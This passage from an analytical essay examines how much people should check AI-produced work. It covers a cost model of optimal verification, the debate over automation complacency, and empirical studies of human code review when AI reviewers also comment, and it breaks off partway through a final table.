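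An error she finds costs *R* minutes to repair. An error she misses costs *c* minutes to deal with later, and somebody else often pays that cost. If a share *q* of the AI's drafts contain an error, checking at first saves *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes for each minute spent. The saving shrinks as she goes on, because she has probably found any error by then. She should stop when another minute of checking saves less than a minute, which gives a best checking time of

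*V* = *k* ln(*q*/*q*₀), where *q*₀ = *k*/(*c* − *R*)

If the AI's error rate is below *q*₀, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and she should not check at all.

Lijo's example uses *k* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, so a missed error wastes ten hours. The threshold *q*₀ is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI errs in 10% of drafts, checking at first saves nearly 12 minutes per minute spent, and it continues to save more time than it takes until about 12 minutes in. If the AI errs in 1% of drafts, that point comes in less than one minute. The table covers several error rates.

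| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

By this standard, people should check a better AI much less. A worker who checks for the right amount of time still ends up with the same share of faulty drafts in her finished work whether the AI errs in 30% of drafts or 1%. A better AI saves her time, but it makes the finished work more accurate only once it is so reliable that she stops checking. Until then, making errors easier to find improves accuracy more than making them rarer.

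Many of the experiments on robots and AI scored people by the share of a few planted errors they caught, but a low score does not prove that they checked too little. A worker who finds 92% of one machine's errors and 15% of a better machine's errors may be checking the right amount in both cases.

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. If an escaped error wastes one hour instead of ten, *q*₀ rises to 10%, and it is not worth checking a machine that errs in one draft out of ten. Students in a laboratory lose little or nothing when a simulated defect escapes, so checking very little could be sensible. Most of them still search carefully for an hour or more, which suggests that they care about doing the task well or about how the experimenter will judge them.

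The formula also doesn't specify whose losses to count. Suppose Maria, who checked parcels in the earlier example, now checks reports written by an AI that errs in 10% of them. Her firm loses 600 minutes to a mistake, but she loses only 60. If she counts only her own losses, she should not check at all, while the firm would want her to spend 12 minutes on each report.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who decide whether to give a task to an AI and how thoroughly to verify the result. When the model includes a reward for verification, more workers verify the AI's output and delegation lowers quality in fewer cases, though the effect varies with workers' abilities. Rational reliance means checking less because the expected benefit of further checking doesn't justify the effort. From here on, that benefit includes preventing harm to other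 people from missed errors, so Maria's decision not to check is not rational reliance.

### What over-trust costs

Over-trust means believing that a system errs less often than it does. Suppose the AI errs in 10% of reports but Maria, who now counts all the time lost to a mistake, believes it errs in 1%. She checks each report for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3. Since she also finds fewer errors to repair, she saves about 12 minutes per report. But errors escape in 8.5% of reports instead of 0.85%. Each escaped error wastes ten hours, so the extra ones add an average of 46 minutes per report, and the net loss is 33.5 minutes per report.

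More generally, someone who underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* loses *k*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per draft, provided she still does some checking. Overestimating it by the same factor loses less time. If the AI errs in 1% of reports and Maria believes it errs in 10%, she spends 11.5 minutes too long on each report but catches a few more errors, for a net loss of 7 minutes. A checker who is unsure of the error rate should therefore lean towards assuming it is high.

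Over-trust is easy to mistake for efficiency because the time saved is visible at once, while the errors surface later, often in somebody else's work. Lijo cites an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% were right. A third group, who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts, took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 on this problem saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to fix.

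The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much. Or they may have had a fair idea of its weaknesses and checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment harms no client. Lijo notes that the published data fit both explanations, and that researchers could tell them apart by varying the stakes or telling participants the model's error rate.

### What the formula assumes

Lijo assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs introduce no new errors, and that the worker never raises a false alarm. The worker decides in advance how long to check and continues for that long even if she finds an error. Until she finds the error, her chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same.

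Lijo varied some of these assumptions. If the worker stops at the first error, the escape rate is no longer constant, but it falls only from 0.84% at an error rate of 2% to 0.60% at 30%. If errors become easier or harder to find as she goes on, the best checking time no longer rises with the logarithm of the error rate. But Lijo proves that, for any pattern of search, a worker who over-trusts the machine spends no more time than a well-informed one and lets through at least as many errors.

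The formula is less realistic about attention, because it assumes a minute of looking is equally effective whatever the worker believes. Some students in the simulated space capsule accepted a wrong diagnosis after opening every reading that contradicted it. If over-trust makes people look less attentively as well as for less time, Maria loses more than 33.5 minutes. The formula also leaves out the low-prevalence effect.

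Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers but not on people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial briefs with nine figures each, and some briefs contained one planted error. It could look up the correct data one line at a time. According to the prompt, each lookup took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

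When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer made more lookups at higher error rates, as the model predicts. But the increase was abrupt. In 96% of the 120 reviews, the reviewer made either nine lookups or none, and it switched from none to nine close to the 4.5% threshold.

Lijo then took 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% and stated a rate of 3% in the prompt. The reviewing model made seven fewer lookups per brief than when the prompt gave the true rate, and it missed wrong figures in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the rate as unverified and then looked up nothing.

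The students in the space capsule sometimes overlooked errors they had looked up, but the AI reviewer missed an error only when it had not opened a line that would have exposed it. An AI model doing arithmetic with costs from its prompt is also a poor stand-in for a person who has to judge the stakes herself. The experiment is therefore better evidence about automated review than about human checkers.

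### The dispute over complacency

Researchers in aviation argued about the need for such a standard long before anyone used AI reviewers. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered, managed fuel and monitored an automated system that detected malfunctions. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others that share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

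After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing malfunctions it missed than people whose system varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people did it very well, regardless of how reliable the system was or whether its reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues described the result as the first experimental evidence that complacency about automation harms performance.

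In 2000, the engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed malfunctions do not prove complacency. An operator with three jobs who divides her attention in the best possible way will still sometimes be looking elsewhere when the system fails. To show that people are complacent, researchers have to work out how often an ideal operator would check the display and then show that people check it less often.

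*Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They thought the system's design might be at fault instead.

The 1993 experiment offers some support for this view, since the problem disappeared when people had nothing else to do. In a busy cockpit, monitoring takes time away from steering, so a sensible operator checks less often. Workload cannot explain the whole result, though, because people had the same three jobs whether their system's reliability was constant or varied. An operator learns more from each check when the system's reliability keeps changing, so she may have good reason to monitor it more closely.

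*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides the kind of benchmark Moray and Inagaki wanted. It calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and applies the result to data from earlier experiments. By this benchmark, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, and the paper concludes that complacency does not explain their poor monitoring.

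That conclusion is debatable, because people can improve and still monitor too little. The benchmark is also open to question. In the sampling model, the best strategy does not depend on how reliable the automation is, whereas in Lijo's model the best checking time depends strongly on the error rate. Both could be right, because the sampling model covers an operator who samples a live system while doing other work, and Lijo's covers the checking of a finished draft. But researchers who used the wrong model could easily call a sensible operator complacent.

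*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency among both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. If complacency came only from mistaken beliefs about a machine, experience should correct it, at least where the machine fails often enough for people to notice. The review gives attention a central role, which may explain why the problem persists. Alternatively, some of these experts may have been dividing their attention sensibly, but researchers lacked a benchmark that would have shown it.

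Complacency can be defined as monitoring a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. This definition includes the benchmark that Moray and Inagaki argued is needed, but it doesn't explain why someone monitors too little. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist, suggested replacing the label with two possibilities in a 2012 paper described by Aerossurance. A person may fail to see a risk, or may see it and accept it. Failing to see the risk resembles over-trust, while accepting it resembles rational reliance if the risk is worth taking.

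Aerossurance applies her idea to a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in 2015. Track workers had walked back from their work site safely while trains were running, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. The team blamed their own complacency, but in Innes-Jones's terms they seem to have misjudged the risk, since one safe walk is almost no evidence of how dangerous the next will be.

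### Do people weigh the cost of checking?

A formula for ideal checking would explain little about behaviour if people ignored the effort and benefits of checking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people weigh them in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. Its suggestions were right 80% of the time, about the same as people working alone. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

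The researchers first varied how hard the AI's suggestions were to check. When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. In the hardest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions if the AI also highlighted its proposed route. Checking whether a highlighted line passes through a wall is much easier than solving a maze of 50 by 50 squares. The highlighting made no detectable difference in easy mazes, where people could quickly find the exit themselves, or in medium mazes, where the researchers had expected it to help.

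An explanation helped only if it made checking easier. When the AI gave its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did without an explanation. In a small exploratory test, the highlighted route turned blue after it passed through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then paid 114 people one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correct answer was worth 50 cents. Social loafing is an unlikely explanation, because each person worked alone and made the final decision. Over-trust alone doesn't explain the change either, because the AI was equally accurate in both halves and the researchers gave no information about its accuracy.

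These results support the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain. They do not show that people check the right amount, since the researchers did not calculate what that would be. The researchers also measured people's answers rather than their effort. In a hard maze, someone might examine the AI's route carefully and still miss that it crosses a wall. That problem affects comparisons between easy and hard mazes more than the test of bonuses, where all the mazes were hard.

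Bonuses made no significant difference to the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues. Professionals who are already careful may have little effort left to add.

There is less direct evidence on checking in everyday chatbot use. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on the advice that companies and other organisations provide through AI, reports that nearly every study measures whether people rely on an answer, but far fewer measure whether they doubt or check it. The review makes a similar point about explanations to Vasconcelos and colleagues. An explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge, whereas links to sources make it easier to verify.

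*The Decision to Verify* (2026) recorded checking in an experiment and found that 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet many still relied too much on the chatbot. Some used the chatbot to verify information instead of comparing several sources. Most participants would therefore have seemed careful if the study had recorded only whether they checked.

Researchers also often assume that people who trust a system check it less. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) questions this and suggests that checking can be routine, as when an accountant reconciles the books of a client she trusts. Its review of earlier work found no direct test of whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use. Surveys that find high trust in an AI are therefore weak evidence that people have stopped checking it.

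### How does anyone know the error rate?

Lijo's formula requires an error rate, and workers rarely have a reliable figure. They can estimate one by checking drafts, but they need a long run without errors to justify stopping. To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below *q*₀, a worker has to check about 3/*q*₀ drafts and find no errors. For the threshold of 0.85% in Lijo's example, this means 352 drafts in a row. The drafts must also be of the same kind, since an AI that summarises contracts well may be poor at summarising medical records.

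Over-trust can persist because people who do not check AI answers get little feedback. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), simulated users can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked or verify it. They learn whether the AI was right only if they verify. If they accept its answer unchecked, they get a less precise signal that tends to make the AI look better than it is.

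Someone who stops checking for good reasons can therefore come to trust the AI too much. If an update makes the AI worse, or the work becomes harder, she won't notice until she learns of an error that got through. Lijo's formula includes only the value of a check for the current draft. But a check also shows whether the AI is still as reliable as before, which makes it somewhat more valuable, so a sensible worker would keep checking a few drafts even below the threshold.

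The same calculation helps to judge experiments in which a machine works perfectly for a while and then fails. Students who skipped the check in the simulated space capsule had little basis for doing so, because the 18 correct diagnoses they had seen rule out only error rates above about 15%. But the robot in the circuit-board experiment marked every defect on 240 boards before it missed one, so people who expected it to miss hardly any were wrong but had judged the evidence well.

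If a machine does worse than its past record suggested, a person who relied on that record has over-trusted it by definition, but she was not careless in forming her belief. To test whether people are bad at judging machines, researchers should compare people's estimates with the evidence they had seen. Comparing the estimates only with the machine's later performance can make people who learned from its record look naive.

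### How can researchers tell the three accounts apart?

In Lijo's formula, loafing, rational reliance and over-trust affect different quantities. A person relies rationally when the error rate or the cost of an escaped error really is low. She over-trusts the machine when she believes the error rate is lower than it is. One way to represent loafing is to suppose she gives less weight to the cost of an escaped error because she shares responsibility for it.

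Suppose again that the AI errs in 10% of reports and that each error that gets past checking loses 600 minutes. If Maria shares responsibility with a colleague and counts only half of that loss, she checks for 8.8 minutes instead of 12.3. If she has sole responsibility but believes the error rate is 1%, she checks for 0.8 minutes. The first figure depends on how much responsibility she feels and the second on how badly she misjudges the AI, so someone who saw only that she checked too little could not tell which was the cause.

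Loafing can also overlap with good sense. If a colleague will review Maria's reports, actually catches 80% of the remaining errors, and can repair each one in ten minutes, an error she misses loses 128 minutes on average instead of 600. Her best checking time is then 4.3 minutes, which is less than she would spend alone. Cutting her checking time makes the pair worse off only if she goes below 4.3 minutes.

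To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to give everyone the same machine output, errors included, and change one other thing at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the machine errs more often than people assume.

| What researchers change | Loafing | Rational reliance | Over-trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| They state the machine's true error rate instead of leaving people to guess | Little change | Little change | More checking |
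| They make one person accountable instead of two people jointly | More checking | No change | Little change |
| They attribute the output to a colleague instead of a machine, with the same known error rate | Possible change in either direction | No change | No change |
| They raise the cost of an escaped error | More checking, but less than a person with sole responsibility would do | More checking, up to the best amount | More checking, but still too little |

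The most direct test of over-trust is to tell people the AI's true error rate. If Maria learns that the AI errs in 10% of reports, and believes it, her checking time should rise from 0.8 minutes to 12.3. Giving people different error rates for the same output, as Lijo did with AI reviewers, shows whether beliefs affect checking, but it separates the three accounts less well because people should check a supposedly better partner less under all of them.

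Participants may also not believe what researchers tell them about an AI's accuracy, as may have happened with the recruiters who overruled Dell'Acqua's "perfect" AI. So researchers need to ask participants how often they think the AI makes mistakes, ideally before and after they see its work.

The best test of loafing is to pay each person the same amount for every error she catches and vary only whether anyone will examine her individual results. If two people share a bonus as well as responsibility, each has less money at stake, so a selfish worker would check less even without any social influence.

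Researchers can test whether people check a machine's work differently from a colleague's by telling them that the same output came from one or the other, while showing the same accuracy record for both. Loafing theory does not predict whose work people would check less, because a machine exerts less social pressure but is also less awkward to correct.

Raising the stakes helps reveal over-trust in cases like that of the consultants. If a missed error means losing only 60 minutes, Maria should not check at all, whether she knows that the AI errs in 10% of reports or believes that it errs in 1%. If the loss rises to 600 minutes, she should check for 12.3 minutes if she knows the 10% rate, but will check for only 0.8 minutes if she believes the rate is 1%. Low stakes, which are usual in laboratory studies, therefore hide over-trust.

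Some earlier experiments contain parts of this design. When Cymek told people in pairs to expect individual feedback, they monitored the automated plant about as much as solo operators did. The automation was the same and people knew no more about it, so over-trust is a poor explanation for the lower effort of pairs without such feedback, and loafing fits best. Vasconcelos and colleagues changed the stakes for people who worked alone, and the results fit rational reliance better. Dell'Acqua changed the stated accuracy of the recruiters' AI, but its real accuracy changed too, so recruiters may have responded to either.

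A stronger experiment would vary both the stated error rate and accountability. If people checked less when they shared responsibility with a machine, but only when nobody had told them how often it errs, they may have taken the word "partner" as a sign that the machine was good at the job. That would be over-trust rather than loafing. If sharing responsibility reduced their checking by as much when they knew the error rate, loafing would be the better explanation.

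Whatever they vary, researchers have to measure effort directly, through time spent, lookups or eye movements, because the share of errors caught can fall for any of the three reasons and also because errors have become rare. Workplace records seldom include effort or beliefs. For example, if software engineers approve a growing share of the code an AI system submits, the code may have improved, or the engineers may trust it too much or feel less responsible for it.

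## What happens to human code review when an AI reviewer comments too?

Code review is one of the few jobs where researchers can follow a redundant check for years, because the software keeps every comment and approval. A programmer who wants to change a shared code base submits a pull request, a proposed change that others review before anyone merges it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The programmer or a tool chooses one or more reviewers, who read the changed lines and comment on them. The programmer replies and revises the code, and the reviewers eventually accept or reject it.

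An AI reviewer is an AI system that comments on a pull request, whoever wrote the code. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, examined 16 such tools on GitHub. Teams can set them to run on every new pull request or only when someone asks. The tools comment next to the changed lines, as a colleague would, or post one general comment on the whole pull request. A human usually still decides whether to merge.

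The human reviewer can often read the AI's findings before she looks at the code, so she may do the second check already knowing what the first one found. In Cymek and Manzey's chemical task, people in that position checked much less than people working alone. Code reviewers have more reasons than those participants to keep reading, since their names appear on their approvals and they also review code to learn how it works.

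Automated reviewers are older than language models. *Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,194 open-source projects that had adopted review bots, which mostly applied fixed rules. After adoption, fewer pull requests each month ended without a merge, and projects rejected unsuccessful ones faster. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) reports that related work by Wessel's group found that maintainers and contributors also communicated less. The bots asked contributors for missing information before a maintainer looked at the code, so maintainers had less to ask, and the drop in communication need not mean that they cared less. In studies of AI reviewers too, less communication could reflect either less effort or less need to ask.

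### An experiment with 29 developers

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how a ready-made review changes what developers find. The 29 participants, all but one working developers, reviewed Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 problems across 12 programs. About 30% were bugs, and the rest, such as duplicated code, made the programs harder to maintain.

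The experiment had three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the first, developers wrote their reviews from scratch. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), which they could edit, cut or extend. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted problem and that they believed an AI had produced. The researchers wrote this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, to see how people would behave with a near-perfect tool.

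| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review they started from (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues they kept from it (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in their final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems in their final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Minutes per review, average (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
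| Different lines that all reviews together commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised in its reviews. The averages in the table imply about 81%, perhaps because the 89% is an average of the percentages in individual reviews.

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported a larger number of minor issues than those who started without it, but no more of the planted problems, which were more serious on average. Two developers from outside the study rated the issues from 1 (minor) to 3 (severe), though they agreed only modestly with each other. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. ChatGPT missed, for example, a bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user asked for hexadecimal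 (base 16).

On average, ChatGPT's review contained 42% of the planted problems. If developers had found half of the remaining 58%, as they did when working alone, their final reviews would have contained about 71%. The actual figure was 50%, so they seem to have found only about one in seven of the problems ChatGPT missed. This is a rough estimate, because it mixes averages with medians. The experiment was also small, and its results are compatible with anything from half to double the odds of finding a planted problem. But reaching 71% would have required odds about 2.4 times as high, so chance alone probably does not explain the shortfall.

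The shortfall still does not prove that developers searched less carefully. ChatGPT may have found mostly obvious problems that developers would have found anyway. If it found only such problems, a developer who searched as hard as ever would still end up with 50%. A better test would look only at the problems ChatGPT missed and compare how often developers found them with and without its review.

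Developers who started from an AI review concentrated on the places it had flagged. Each commented on about as many lines as developers who started from scratch, but different developers commented on the same lines. Some of this overlap is automatic, because developers who keep the same AI comments cover the same lines. But they also seem to have added fewer comments of their own elsewhere. For one program, three developers who started from scratch raised eight issues in places the other two had not mentioned, while the three who started from ChatGPT's review raised only three such issues. A team that assigns two reviewers to a pull request would lose some of the benefit of the second reviewer if both started from the same AI review.

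Developers with an AI review took longer on average, though the difference could be due to chance. Even the complete review did not speed them up. They had to read each comment and check it against the code. Like the radiologists whose eye movements Gommers and colleagues tracked, they seem to have redirected their effort rather than reduced it. The experiment also gave them little opportunity for social loafing, since each developer was responsible for the final review.

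Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Spadini and colleagues showed some of 85 participants existing review comments before they began. The comments helped people find specific types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked, so seeing somebody else's comments first does not always narrow a reviewer's search.

Outside the laboratory, developers act on far fewer AI comments. Sun and colleagues found that 60% of valid human comments led to a change in the code, compared with between 0.9% and 19.2% of valid AI comments. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human suggestions. These figures can be reconciled with the laboratory result because a reviewer can keep an AI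 comment in her review with almost no effort, whereas the author has to change the code. Keeping 89% of the AI's issues is therefore weak evidence that reviewers trusted them.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers see an automated review only after finishing their own, but developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar mostly preferred to see the AI's review first. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten of them review two real pull requests from the company. For one, an AI assistant first summarised the change and listed possible problems. For the other, it answered questions only when asked. The researchers chose this second arrangement partly because of the narrowing that Tufano and colleagues had found.

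Most participants in Aðalsteinsson and colleagues' study liked having the AI review first, especially for large pull requests and unfamiliar code, though this order makes it hardest to keep the human and AI checks independent. One worried about being "colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. Another would let the AI do most of the work when a change was small and low-risk, which sounds like rational reliance. Some proposed looking for problems themselves and then asking the AI what they had missed. The study collected opinions and observations and did not measure effort or bugs, so it shows only which arrangement developers would choose.

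### Two years of reviews at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed workplace evidence. It analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

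| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| – with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| – with only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| Number of pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

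At first sight, people seem to have stopped reviewing because an AI was doing it. Nearly all of the fall in human reviews came from reviews in which a person wrote something, as you would expect if reviewers were becoming less thorough.

Reviewers kept giving written feedback about as often as before, but on a smaller share of the code. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number with such a comment rose by about two thirds. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, which makes the average per person slightly higher than before. He and colleagues also report that the median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled.

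This fits limited attention better than loafing. A reviewer who approves twice as many pull requests without comment has probably spent less time on each, unless she also doubled her reviewing hours. She may have too much to read, and she might have done the same without an AI reviewer. He and colleagues measured how long pull requests waited for review but not how long anyone spent reading them, so their data cannot settle whether reviewers were loafing or overloaded.

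Late in the study, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. When managers exempt a change from human review, the lack of review is not evidence of how hard reviewers were willing to work. AI review reached the whole company at about the same time as the new target. He and colleagues therefore describe the trends in review but do not estimate how much of them the AI reviewers caused.

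It looks unlikely that reviewers were just avoiding AI-written code, an alternative explanation that arises because AI had written about 90% of pull requests by the end of the study. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments after the target took effect.

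The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its code through careful human review, not by doing that review faster. Among merged pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly over the same period, so by this measure there was no sudden drop in quality, though it misses bugs that nobody has noticed yet and code that is hard to maintain.

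Newman and colleagues used 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people to ask developers at another large software company what had changed for them. Of the 322 who answered the relevant questions, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half (56%) said they now put more effort into verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem. Some interviewees said that AI removed small mistakes and freed them to think about design.

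Others said they were overloaded, and Newman and colleagues report that fatigue can lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to review code did not find it easier to keep up with the volume, and some worried about relying on AI too much. These answers are better evidence that people worked harder than that they worked less hard, because Torka and colleagues' review found that people noticed when they put more effort into teamwork but not when they put in less.

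### Who reviews what on GitHub

A single company with an ambitious target may be unusual. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined who left review comments in popular GitHub projects. They compared pull requests by people with those by coding agents, AI systems that write code and submit it themselves. The table shows the results for projects that received both kinds of pull request.

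| Who left a review | Written by a person (5,574) | Written by a coding agent (9,616) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 28.9% |
| Only AI | 34.7% | 41.0% |
| Only people | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| People and AI | 14.3% | 24.4% |
| Any person | 30.8% | 30.1% |

People reviewed about 30% of pull requests, whoever had written the code, but they were much more likely to be the only reviewers when a person had written it.

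The same counts give a rough test of whether AI comments discourage people from reviewing. For code by people, a human reviewed 29% of the pull requests that an AI had reviewed and 32% of those that no AI had reviewed. For code by agents, the figures were 37% and 17%. If AI comments generally discouraged people, human reviews would probably be less common on AI-reviewed pull requests in both groups, but they were less common only for code by people.

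This comparison cannot establish cause and effect, because important changes may get both human and AI reviewers. Some projects may also run AI reviewers on everything. Some human comments are not reviews. On agent-written code, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on code written by people.

Duma and colleagues also warn that they could not detect when someone read a pull request without commenting. They counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer had studied it closely before merging it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, approvals without comments made up more than half of all human reviews even before AI reviewers became common, and Duma's method would not have counted them.

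### When AI gives reviewers more to check

The clearest evidence that AI can increase a reviewer's effort comes from Meta. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that reads a human reviewer's comment and writes code to fix the problem. The tool was meant to help code authors respond faster, but reviewers saw the proposed fixes too.

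In a randomised trial in October and November 2024, pull requests with the AI's fixes spent 5.5% longer in review. Reviewers also spent more time looking at them, 5.5% more according to the study's text but 6.7% more according to its table of results. Engineers said they felt they had to vet the AI's fixes before accepting a change. In a second trial, Meta hid the fixes from reviewers unless they chose to open them, and the slowdown almost disappeared. Pull request authors accepted about as many fixes as before.

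These reviewers checked the AI's fixes even though the author would also see each one and could reject it. Their sense of responsibility seems to have outweighed any temptation to leave the checking to someone else. But the trial did not test whether reviewers inspect code less carefully when an AI has already inspected it. The AI wrote new code in response to the reviewers' comments, and they reviewed that too. A tool that lists bugs in the author's code could also add work, as it seems to have done for the developers in Tufano's study, while giving reviewers a reason to search less for bugs themselves.

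Reviewers may also have spent longer on the page because it contained more text. Meta recorded viewing time for the whole pull request, so the time reviewers spent on the author's code could have fallen even while the total rose.

### Why fewer comments do not prove less effort

Researchers often measure human reviewers' effort by counting their comments, because every code-hosting site stores them. This measure has several weaknesses, most of which make reviewers look lazier than they are once an AI starts commenting.

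Human reviewers may comment less because an AI has already made the easy comments. Suppose a careful reviewer would find eight problems in a pull request, but an AI has already pointed out five small ones. She has three left to report, so her comments fall by more than 60%, even though she reads every line as carefully as before. In Tufano's study, developers who started from ChatGPT's review added about 4.7 issues of their own, compared with 7.7 for those who started from scratch, yet they spent no less time. The overlap could be large, since Zhong and colleagues found that over 95% of AI comments concern defects or improvements to the code. Human comments also include questions, explanations and remarks about testing.

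A reviewer who studies a change for half an hour and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who approves it at a glance. As AI reviewers and coding tools remove more mistakes before a person looks, careful reviews that end without a comment should become more common.

The share of pull requests with a human comment will also fall if the number of pull requests grows faster than the number of human reviewers, even if each reviewer comments as often as before. Projects tend to adopt AI reviewers together with tools that write code, and the AI reviewers may themselves attract more submissions. Xu and colleagues found that submissions rose sharply at first after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer.

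The number of comments per line of code is also an unreliable measure of reviewers' attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen in open-source AI projects, for all types of pull request, and called this "suggestive of reduced attention". But the rate also falls when pull requests get longer. At He's company, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so a reviewer who kept writing two comments on each would see her rate fall by 43% without reading any less.

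Even the direction of a trend can depend on how researchers count reviews. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed how people review agent-written code on GitHub. They found that it received more or less independent review than human-written code, depending on whether they counted the developer who had asked an agent for a change as its reviewer or its author. They also warn that bot comments can make a project look more thoroughly reviewed than it is. About half of the comments at He's company came from bots, so a count that included them could hide a fall in human reviewing.

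None of this shows that reviewers have kept up their effort. Some of the approvals without comments at He's company probably followed only a quick glance. But a record of comments looks much the same whether reviewers are loafing, overloaded, sensibly relying on a good tool, or reading carefully and finding nothing to add.

### A trial that would settle it

A company could answer this question by running its AI reviewer on every pull request and randomly choosing whether the human reviewer sees its comments from the start or only after submitting their own review. Because the AI would review all the code, researchers would know which defects it had missed in both groups and could compare how often people found them. Existing studies do not provide this comparison.

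The company would also need to record how long each reviewer looked at each file, and keep its approval rules and reviewers' workloads the same for both groups. To have enough known defects, researchers could plant some and automatically block them from reaching users. If reviewers wrote fewer comments when they saw the AI's comments first, the other two measures would help explain why.

| Time spent reading the code | AI-missed defects that people found | Most likely explanation |
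|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The AI had already made some of their comments |
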